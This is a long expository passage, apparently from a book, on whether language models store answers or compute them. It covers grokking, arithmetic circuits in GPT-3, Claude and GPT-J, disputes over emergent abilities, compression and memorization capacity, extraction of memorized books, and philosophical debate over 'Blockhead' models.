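Networks also differ in the procedure they learn. *The Clock and the Pizza* describes networks that add by a different geometric method, and some that use several imperfect copies of it at once. The method a network learns depends partly on its width. Nanda and colleagues' explanation is therefore correct for the networks they analyzed, but others need their own analysis.

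### From sums to language

The network's ability is very narrow. It has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, and it cannot work with a different divisor. Freeborn thinks it does grasp the structure of this one task, but sees no sign that it understands arithmetic in general. A complete table of 12,769 answers would match it on every possible input. Its behaviour is evidence against lookup only because the researchers knew which answers were in its training data.

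Other researchers have found delayed generalization outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*. It is harder to look for in large language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that these models go through most of their training text only about once, so they rarely have a long period in which they have memorized everything but not yet generalized. Nanda and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small network trained on five-digit addition. When it received new sums at every step, it improved suddenly but had no gap in performance between old and new sums. The gap appeared when they restricted training to 700 sums.

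*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorted test sentences by whether the model had already seen their key phrases in training. For five points of grammar, the model learned to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones first with familiar phrases, and only after a delay with new ones. Most of the improvement in the model's compression of the test material for new phrases came during that delay. This resembles grokking, but nobody has identified the procedure behind it in as much detail as for the circles.

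Varma and colleagues expect large models to change less abruptly than small ones. Predicting text takes many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and a network may learn them at different speeds. There may also be many solutions between pure storage and a general rule. A large model could then compute some answers while still retrieving others.

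## Addition in large language models

Researchers trained the networks in the grokking experiments only on sums. A language model's training data includes sums only where they happen to appear in ordinary text, so its arithmetic is a better test of whether more parameters and more text can produce a new ability. Addition also has exact answers, and researchers already know what a table of sums and a rule for adding would look like.

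### GPT-3's sums

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) tested eight language models of different sizes, the largest of which was GPT-3. None had special training in arithmetic. Each prompt contained up to fifty solved examples, followed by a question such as "What is 48 plus 76?" Each test had 2,000 random problems, and only exactly correct answers counted.

| Parameters | Sums of numbers up to 99 | Sums of numbers up to 999 |
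|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 100% | 80.4% |

GPT-3 got about a quarter of four-digit sums right and about a tenth of five-digit sums. Both a lookup table built from text and a procedure that sometimes makes mistakes would show this decline. Any particular long sum appears in text less often than a short one, so the table is less likely to contain it, and a longer sum gives the procedure more chances to make a mistake.

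To check for memorization, Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for the 2,000 three-digit sums in the test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17, or 0.8%. A model that could only retrieve whole sums would therefore have scored about 1%, but GPT-3 scored 80%. The search would have missed sums set out in columns or with the two numbers reversed, but memorization could explain the score only if the search missed more than 98% of the stored sums. The search did not cover two-digit sums. There are only 10,000 of them, so GPT-3's perfect score on those is weaker evidence against a lookup table.

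GPT-3's mistakes often looked like a failure to carry a 1. In 556 + 497, for example, someone who forgets to carry from the last column gets 1043 instead of 1053. Brown and colleagues took these mistakes as a sign that the model was trying to compute the answer. This is weaker evidence than the search, because a program that blended stored answers to similar sums might also be off by ten.

However, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models' arithmetic accuracy correlates closely with how often the numbers occur in text. GPT-3 was generally poor at adding large numbers but could add 12345678 + 87654321, which people probably write more often than most eight-digit sums. The school method, by contrast, works equally well for any digits. A network might still use a procedure but do worse on unfamiliar numbers if it has seen too few examples of them to represent them well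 internally. GPT-3's results rule out a table of whole three-digit sums, but they don't show that it had learned a general rule.

### Was the improvement sudden?

Most of the improvement in three-digit addition came between the last two models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made such jumps famous in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Starting from Anderson's essay, they defined an emergent ability as one that large models have and smaller ones lack, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They listed three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters and four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion.

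Another example relevant to the dispute about scale is a test called Word in Context, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the design change they had proposed.

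But the size at which an ability appears can vary. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports about 98% accuracy on three-digit sums for a version of Google's Gemma 2 with only about two billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

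| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 95% |

From the second row to the fourth, the number of digits the model gets right rises on average from three to four and a half, while its score on whole answers rises more than sevenfold. If larger models get steadily better at predicting each digit, all-or-nothing scoring can make the improvement look sudden.

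Schaeffer and colleagues asked four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scores jumped as the models got larger when only fully correct answers counted, but improved smoothly when the researchers rescored the same answers by how many changes it would take to correct each one. They also enlarged the test, because a model that gets one sum in 10,000 right will almost always score zero on 200 questions and look unable to add. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

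"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports a similar pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed there depended on one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The paper also shows that a harsh enough scoring rule can make image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that exact scoring could hide gradual progress, and that on six BIG-Bench tasks small models were already giving the right answers higher probabilities while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because emergence also appeared on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scores also hide gradual progress, because a model gets no credit until it gives the right option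 the highest probability.

The scoring argument explains much of the jump in addition, but perhaps not all of it. If every three-digit sum had an answer of three independent digits, the scores of Brown and colleagues would imply that the model with 6.7 billion parameters got 21% of digits right, the one with 13 billion got 44%, and GPT-3 got 93%. The five smaller models would range from 11% to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures rise much more smoothly than the original scores, but they still bend sharply after 6.7 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues could not have seen a bend there, because none of their four models had 13 billion parameters. The calculation is rough, since many of the answers have four digits and a missed carry affects the next digit. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that digits are not really independent.

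### What a smooth curve leaves open

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts" in larger models. His results don't support such a broad claim, because they concern the models' answers and not how the models produce them. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, a procedure gradually replaced stored answers, so a change of method can be smooth. Scores can also jump without any change of method, as the p⁵ example shows. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think Schaeffer's work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

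All-or-nothing scoring also suits many purposes. An invoice with one wrong digit in the total is wrong, so a model that gets about 60% of digits right is of little use to someone who needs correct totals, while one that gets about 99% right is very useful.

In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a finding that some abilities appear once a model's training penalty falls below a certain level, whether or not the scoring is all-or-nothing. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, which is hard to attribute to a scoring rule. But those changes happened while small models were being trained, so they don't show what happens as models get larger.

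*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes jumps that a threshold creates from "mechanistic" emergence, in which a large model works in a qualitatively different way from a small one. Mechanistic emergence is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, and finding it requires looking inside the models.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found neither an enormous memorized table of sums nor the addition method taught in school.

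They used a technique that *Circuit Tracing* explains in detail. It replaces parts of the network with an imitation whose units are easier to interpret, and then traces how those units affect one another. For 36 + 59, the calculation runs along two paths at once:

1. One path works with approximate sizes. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at "something near 92".
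2. The other path works with last digits. Units that respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a stored result, that the sum ends in 5.
3. The network combines the two. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The second path contains a real but small lookup table, with 100 pairs of last digits rather than the 10,000 pairs of numbers up to 99. Levesque's Book B uses a table of the same size, but then carries digits from column to column, whereas Claude gets the tens from its estimate of the total.

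The model also used the entry for 6 and 9 in texts that contain no plus sign. In one academic citation, it had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the entry helped produce the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model was using the entry to add. In (4 + 5) × 3, the model used the 9 as an intermediate result and answered 27. The method is a mixture of table and procedure, because it reuses one stored fact in many calculations that would each need a separate entry in a table of whole problems.

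When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method, including the carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations but had to find its own way to add. Claude's description is therefore poor evidence of how it adds. GPT-3's missed carries were likewise only weak evidence that it carried digits.

The tracing captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even for short questions, and some of what it shows may come from the imitation of Claude rather than Claude itself. Changing an entry and getting the predicted error is a good check on the tracing, but the researchers could do this for only a few examples.

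### Circles inside ordinary language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. The researchers then mainly examined GPT-J, whose design is simpler.

They found that the model represents each number as a point on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The position along the spring grows with the number. The model also places the number on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 36 + 59, two of the circles work like this:

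- On the circle of 10, 36 is six-tenths of a turn from the start and 59 is nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which end at the position for numbers ending in 5.
- On the circle of 100, they are 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn from the start. Together they make 0.95 of a turn, the position of 95.

As in the network of Nanda and colleagues, the models combine the circles, because neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart on a single one. The numbers 36 and 136 fall at the same point on the circle of 100 but at different positions along the spring. Unlike that network, these models learned their method from general text.

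To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum. They then replaced the model's internal state for the new number with the point on the helix for the original one, and measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. Inserting the model's original state raised the score by 8.34 on the model's internal scale. The helix alone raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, and a smooth curve with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the model's state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

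The later layers seem to first combine the helices for the two numbers into one for their sum, then turn that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices, and only suppose that it uses trigonometric identities. They also allow that this may be one of several methods working together, especially in Llama. Their evidence still suggests that the model follows a procedure, in which it looks up where each number belongs and then works out the position of the sum.

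### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They examined the individual units, or neurons, that affect the answer in GPT-J, Pythia and two sizes of Llama 3. The smaller Llama needed only 200 neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the layer's total, to answer correctly.

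Each neuron responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. In 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron responded because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all the answers in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raised those of answers between 140 and 165, only 158 would be raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics and could match 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums.

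They also examined the model at earlier stages of training. The heuristics developed gradually and already explained most of its arithmetic early on. Unlike in grokking, there was no sign that they had replaced an older method. A language model may therefore improve at addition by collecting more and better rules, without switching from a table to an algorithm. That would count against emergence in the strict sense, though it would not make the model a table of sums.

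The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 might implement an independent rule, or it might respond to a position on the circle of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's neurons respond in regular cycles, and that a formula based on the helix preserved about 75% of the accuracy the neurons produced. Nikankin and colleagues accept an earlier finding that such cycles matter but think they are only part of a more complicated mechanism. Claude's two paths fit both accounts, since the approximate total and the last digit could come from two heuristics or from positions on a large circle and a small one.

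The disagreement is about whether the neurons all contribute to one calculation on the helix or act as separate rules that happen to overlap. In the first case, the model has an algorithm, though perhaps an imprecise one. In the second, it will fail wherever too few rules apply. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied did worse with larger numbers, which is consistent with either gaps between rules or a helix that represents large numbers less precisely.

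Later research has not settled how language models do arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) investigates whether the same neurons also handle sums in words or computer code. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding "remains open". But none of these accounts describes a table of whole sums. The bag of heuristics comes closest, because it consists of stored patterns, but the network still has to combine many of them to get an answer.

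### Longer numbers

A rule for addition should work for numbers of any length. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on sums of up to nine digits and found that its method changed with the number of digits, so the model had not learned one general rule. Transformers can learn such a rule, however. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer on addition alone and verified its procedure completely, including rare cases.

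Long sums are difficult for a language model partly because it writes from left to right. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000. Adding 1 to the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer, so the model has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. It has a fixed number of layers to do this, however long the numbers are.

Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. Wei and colleagues report an experiment in which writing out steps helped models with as few as 40 million parameters add eight-digit numbers, once they had been trained to do so. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) gave models examples with up to five digits and tested them on sums with up to thirty digits. More detailed steps improved GPT-3's accuracy on both familiar and longer lengths. The written steps serve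 the same purpose as the scrap paper in Levesque's rooms. A model can use different methods with and without written steps, so failing with one method doesn't show that it will fail with the other.

Changes in wording cause a different kind of failure. *Language Model Behavior* reports that models' answers to word problems could change after small alterations that left the solution the same, and that irrelevant details lowered GPT-3's scores. The difficulty may lie in working out which sum the question requires rather than in adding. Even so, these failures show that the early models relied on familiar phrasing in a way that a person who understood the problem would not.

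### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

By 2025, developers had trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of steps before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared some of these models with similar ones that answered directly, using puzzles they could make harder one piece at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

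The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models had a growing advantage as the puzzles got harder. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that extra reasoning only delays this collapse, which they took as evidence of fundamental limits.

A short rule solves the Tower of Hanoi, but a stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. A model that followed the rule and got 99.9% of moves right would complete all 1,023 correctly only 36% of the time. With fifteen disks, which take 32,767 moves, it would practically never succeed. The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues applies here in reverse, since all-or-nothing scoring can turn a steady rate of small slips into an apparent collapse. A table that ran out of stored solutions would fail too, so the collapse doesn't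 show whether a model was following the rule or looking up answers.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which its human co-author says Claude Opus mostly wrote, objects that some of the test's puzzles had no solution, that some answers ran into output length limits, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. It proposes letting models give solutions in other forms so that a test can distinguish "reasoning from typing".

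The objection that some puzzles were impossible is decisive for those puzzles, since no method could have solved them. Accepting other kinds of answer helps less in deciding whether a model uses a lookup table or a procedure. A short program for the Tower of Hanoi would show that a model can state the rule, but textbooks have printed such programs for decades, so the model might have memorized one. A puzzle with an unfamiliar rule would be a better test.

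Current models can work through long problems step by step or write a program and run it. To add two thirty-digit numbers, a model with access to a computer only needs to copy them into a line of code, and the computer does the adding. This overcomes the practical weakness that the tests on long numbers exposed. But the rule for adding is then in the computer's arithmetic, and the network's part is to recognize when to use it, so a correct answer doesn't show that the network has learned a rule for numbers of any length.

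## How much text a language model stores

Most text follows no rule as short as the one for addition, so a language model could calculate sums and still retrieve most of its sentences from memory. Researchers can use the link between prediction and compression to measure how much text a model has stored. If the model has memorized a passage, anyone who has the model needs fewer bits to describe that passage.

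### Coding a likely word and an unlikely one

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any language model into a file compressor. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model, and the text so far is "She put the kettle on the". The model gives "stove" a probability of 1/2 and "piano" a probability of 1/64.

1. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible next word and as long as that word's probability.
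2. She keeps the segment for the word that really comes next, divides it in the same way for the word after that, and continues to the end of the text.
3. She sends a binary fraction that picks out the last segment.
4. The receiver's model produces the same divisions, so he can see which segments contain the fraction and read off the words.

Each halving of the segment adds about one bit to the fraction, so better predictions make files shorter. "Stove" takes one bit and "piano" takes six, whereas picking a word from a list of 50,000 without a model would take almost 16.

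Conversely, an ordinary compressor can be used to predict the next word. Each candidate word adds some number of bits to the compressed file, and each extra bit halves that candidate's probability.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photographs and recorded speech. Their compressors included Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, and a small transformer they trained on Wikipedia alone. The figures below are compressed sizes as a percentage of the original.

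| Compressor | Text | Text, counting the compressor's own size | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7zip) | 23.0 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 14,008.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla compressed all three kinds of data best, even though it had hardly been exposed to images or sound. But its parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and a receiver who didn't already have them would need them to unpack the file. Chinchilla saves about 0.15 gigabytes more than LZMA2 on each gigabyte of text, so the sender would have to compress nearly 1,000 gigabytes of similar text before the savings matched the size of the parameters. The small transformer saves space on Wikipedia even when its parameters are counted, but it more than doubles the size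 of photographs and speech.

Delétang and colleagues conclude that every amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save. They also mention another way of counting, in which the sender and receiver both start with an untrained model and train it as the text arrives. The sender then has to supply only the training program, which is short, so a large model's size counts against it much less.

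### Random strings

A model's size on disk is an upper limit on what it can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models store in practice by training small language models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. Random strings contain no regularities, so a model can describe one in fewer than 704 bits only by storing some of it. If a trained model needs 104 bits to describe a string, it has memorized the other 600.

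The models memorized small collections completely, but with larger collections the total number of memorized bits reached a ceiling. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. The ceiling rose in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of those bits do not store memorized data.

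Morris and colleagues call their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter a lower bound, because training may not find the most compact way to store the strings. The figure also varies with the material stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 for invented facts. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied a measure like that of Morris and colleagues to invented people and got between 2.5 and 3.3. Song and Ye got about 0.8 for their arithmetic networks.

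### Eight billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

Meta's Llama 3 has a version with 8 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Shieber estimates that English carries five bits per word, so the training text would take up 55 trillion bits, or about 7 terabytes, even with ideal compression. That is about 1,900 times as much information as the model could hold, so it can't contain a word-for-word copy of all the text.

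At five bits per word, a book of 80,000 words contains about 400,000 bits, so 28.8 billion bits would still hold some 70,000 books if the model stored nothing else. This estimate is generous because five bits per word is enough only for a system that already predicts English very well, and predicting English takes parameters too. The calculation also extrapolates from a result for models with at most 20 million parameters to a model 400 times larger.

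### When real text exceeds the capacity

With real text, a model can save bits without memorizing anything. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training passage that contains a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰, followed by the 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply will give those digits a high probability whether or not it saw them in training. To separate memorization from generalization, the researchers compare the trained model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on far more text. Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150. The trained model has then memorized 50 bits about that passage, and the rest of what it saves comes from regularities that the reference model has also learned.

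Morris and colleagues trained models on increasingly large collections of web text. The amount memorized rose at first and then fell. Predictions for new text got worse as the collection approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the collection exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, which makes it generalize. They call this change "grokking", a looser use of the term than in the arithmetic experiments, where the change came with longer training on the same data. But the effect is in the same direction as in the ungrokking experiments, where more examples favoured computing answers over storing them.

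Models trained on very small collections could complete every 64-token training passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on the largest collections completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, and Morris and colleagues conclude that these completions all came from generalization. However, they had removed every duplicate from their text. Developers of large models cannot do this as thoroughly, and famous passages appear on the web many times.

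### Books that models can recite

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for such passages in 14 models whose parameters are public. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training. For each book and model, they did the following:

1. They took a stretch of 100 tokens, then another starting ten characters later, and so on to the end of the book.
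2. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each stretch and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.
3. They counted the continuation as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.
4. They worked out what share of the book lay inside at least one extracted continuation.

A threshold of 0.1% is stricter than it sounds, because to reach it a model must give the 50 tokens an average probability of about 87% each. At this threshold, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows results for higher thresholds, with a less famous novel for comparison.

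| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 had also memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about half of *The Alchemist*. For most of the 200 books, such as *Sandman Slim*, coverage was below 2%, and the model could produce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Given the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it wrote out an almost perfect copy of the 304-page book. The researchers supplied only the chapter headings where it stopped.

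Cooper and colleagues also ran the same test on a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as one in 10¹⁵. The high probabilities for *Harry Potter* therefore come from memorization rather than a general ability to predict how novels continue.

Commercial chatbots have memorized books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of its trials with other books recovered 10% or less.

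Some published figures are less reliable. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticizes a claim that models with extra training can reproduce 85–90% of some books. That figure includes any five-word match, and a phrase such as "two cups on the table" may match by coincidence. Researchers normally require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

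Short matches can overstate how much a model has memorized. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a model completed Wikipedia passages from its training data with the exact next ten tokens 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.8% for similar passages written after its training. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore ordinary prediction. The same comparison shows that extraction also misses a lot of memorized text, because some book passages have probabilities far above those of unseen text but still much too low for anyone to obtain them by prompting the model.

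These results are compatible with the capacity estimate. At five bits per word, a book the length of *Harry Potter* would take up less than two-millionths of what a 70-billion-parameter model can store. A model can therefore store some entire books even though it has room for only a tiny fraction of its training text. Repetition probably determines much of what it stores, because it is trained more often on predicting passages that many websites quote.

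### The blurry JPEG

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that language models store text inexactly. He begins with a German construction company that photocopied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. In the copy, all three were labelled 14.13, because the photocopier had saved space by storing a single image for labels that looked alike. The copy was legible, so nobody could see that it was wrong.

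Chiang compares ChatGPT's invented facts to those labels. He argues that a model that keeps only a compressed version of the web has to fill the gaps with something plausible. He adds that losing the original wording makes ChatGPT look cleverer than it is, because people take a paraphrase as a sign of understanding and an exact quotation as a sign of rote learning.

The comparison explains confident errors well, but it is wrong about some of the storage. Chiang wrote that anyone looking for an exact sequence would find only an approximation, but language models store some text exactly, including text from *Harry Potter*.

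Chiang also concedes a point that weakens his conclusion. He imagines a file with a million worked examples of arithmetic and says the best way to compress it would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. Suppose each line adds two random numbers from 0 to 999. The two numbers take about 20 bits, and no method can shorten them. Storing the answer takes another 11 bits, or 11 million for the whole file, but an addition program of a few hundred or a few thousand bits could replace all the answers.

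So the pressure to compress can favour learning a rule over keeping a blurred copy. Chiang accepted this in principle but denied that it had happened, citing GPT-3's mistakes with large numbers. That was a fair reading of GPT-3's scores in 2023, but researchers have since looked inside such models and found methods that work out sums by combining stored pieces. Yetman argues more generally that compression and internal representation are compatible, because a model may come to represent what its training text describes by compressing that text.

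### From compression to understanding

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that language models' test scores rise almost in a straight line with their ability to compress text. That relationship holds among language models, and it doesn't show that compressing text well requires understanding it or that every compressor is somewhat intelligent. The program gzip replaces repeated strings with pointers to their earlier occurrences. It reduces Wikipedia to a third of its size without representing any of the subjects Wikipedia covers. When Delétang and colleagues used gzip in reverse to continue half-finished photographs, it produced mostly noise, while the continuations from the language model Chinchilla were incoherent but recognizably smoother.

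No percentage below gzip's 32% marks the point where understanding starts. Some text is predictable from shallow patterns such as spelling and stock phrases, and a system can save most of the available bits before it needs to follow an argument. The last few bits it saves may matter most. In a detective story, the murderer's name on the final page takes almost no bits to encode for a reader who has solved the case and a few bits for anyone else, a difference that hardly changes the size of the file.

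A short description can also be a poor guide to new cases. Yetman discusses BERT, an early language model that researchers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It had learned the rule that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. This rule is very short and was right for most examples in the usual tests. But it wrongly implies that "the lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "the judge thanked the lawyer", and BERT failed when researchers gave it pairs of this kind.

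Compression is therefore good evidence that a model has found regularities in its data, and the bits it saves on unseen text measure how well those regularities carry over to similar text. But the size of a file can't show whether they are the regularities that a person who understood the subject would use.

### Are language models Blockheads?

Some critics still think language models are close to Block's machine. Yetman quotes Dentella and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that the models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns". He takes this as a claim about how the models work, one that experiments can test.

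Researchers trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any information about the rules or the board. For one version, they left a quarter of all possible games out of the training data, then tested the network on ordinary games. It chose a legal move 99.98% of the time. A lookup table of the training games would have had no entry for many of those positions.

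The other experiment used an ordinary language model and colour codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. The model received sixty codes with their names, all from one region of the spectrum, and had to name colours from other regions. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the whole system, which gave each code a new name but kept neighbouring colours next to each other. No website contains these pairs, yet the model scored 36%. When the researchers assigned the names at random, it scored 13%.

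The Othello network was trained only on Othello, so it shows what this type of network can do but not what a chatbot does. The colour experiment tested a real language model, but the model was wrong nearly two times out of three. Yetman concludes only that such models do not always act as lookup tables, and the experiments are enough to support that.

He will say that a model represents something only if one of its internal states carries information about the thing in a form the rest of the network can use, and helps to cause reliable behaviour. Good answers alone are not enough. Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a small second network trained to read a feature from the first one's internal numbers. But a probe can detect a different feature from the one they are looking for. In one study, probes distinguished true statements from false ones with up to 97% accuracy but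 did far worse on the same statements with a "not" added, so they had probably detected something that usually accompanies truth. A better test is to change the state and see whether the output changes to match, as Anthropic's researchers did with the stored sum of 6 and 9.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner suggest treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis, which researchers should assume until evidence rules it out. Psychologists who study animals treat reflexes and simple conditioning the same way. Millière and Buckner think the evidence does rule Blockhead out. They say models can recite large parts of their training data but can also flexibly blend patterns from it into something new. They add that some empiricist philosophers have held that human thought is basically a flexible copying of past experience.

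"A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models" describes the Redescription Fallacy, which is to argue that a model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens or multiplies numbers. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. The description is accurate, but it doesn't settle what the parts can do when arranged in the right way.

One piece of evidence comes from SCAN, a set of artificial commands. A network learns, for example, that "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and then has to carry out combinations missing from its training. Early networks did badly, but later transformers reached good or perfect scores, some with design changes and others with extra or more varied training. These results show that transformers can learn to recombine familiar pieces, but not that a model trained on ordinary text will do so unaided.

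As in the argument against scale, the word "patterns" can mean either stored passages or rules. The description by Dentella and colleagues fits Llama 3.1 reciting *Harry Potter* if "patterns" means stored passages, but it fits the rotated colours only if the word means rules. The comparison with Blockhead is therefore right for some of a model's answers and wrong for others, and readers can't tell which kind an answer is from its fluency.

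Because a language model can store text from its training data, it is hard to judge by its exam results. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* compares the problem to a student finding the answer key online. A large model's training data include conversations by hundreds of millions of people and hundreds of thousands of academic papers, so they may contain a close copy of a question that looks original to an examiner. Millière and Buckner note that many researchers therefore want proof that the test questions were absent from the training data before they compare a model's score with a person's.

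## New mathematical proofs as a test against retrieval

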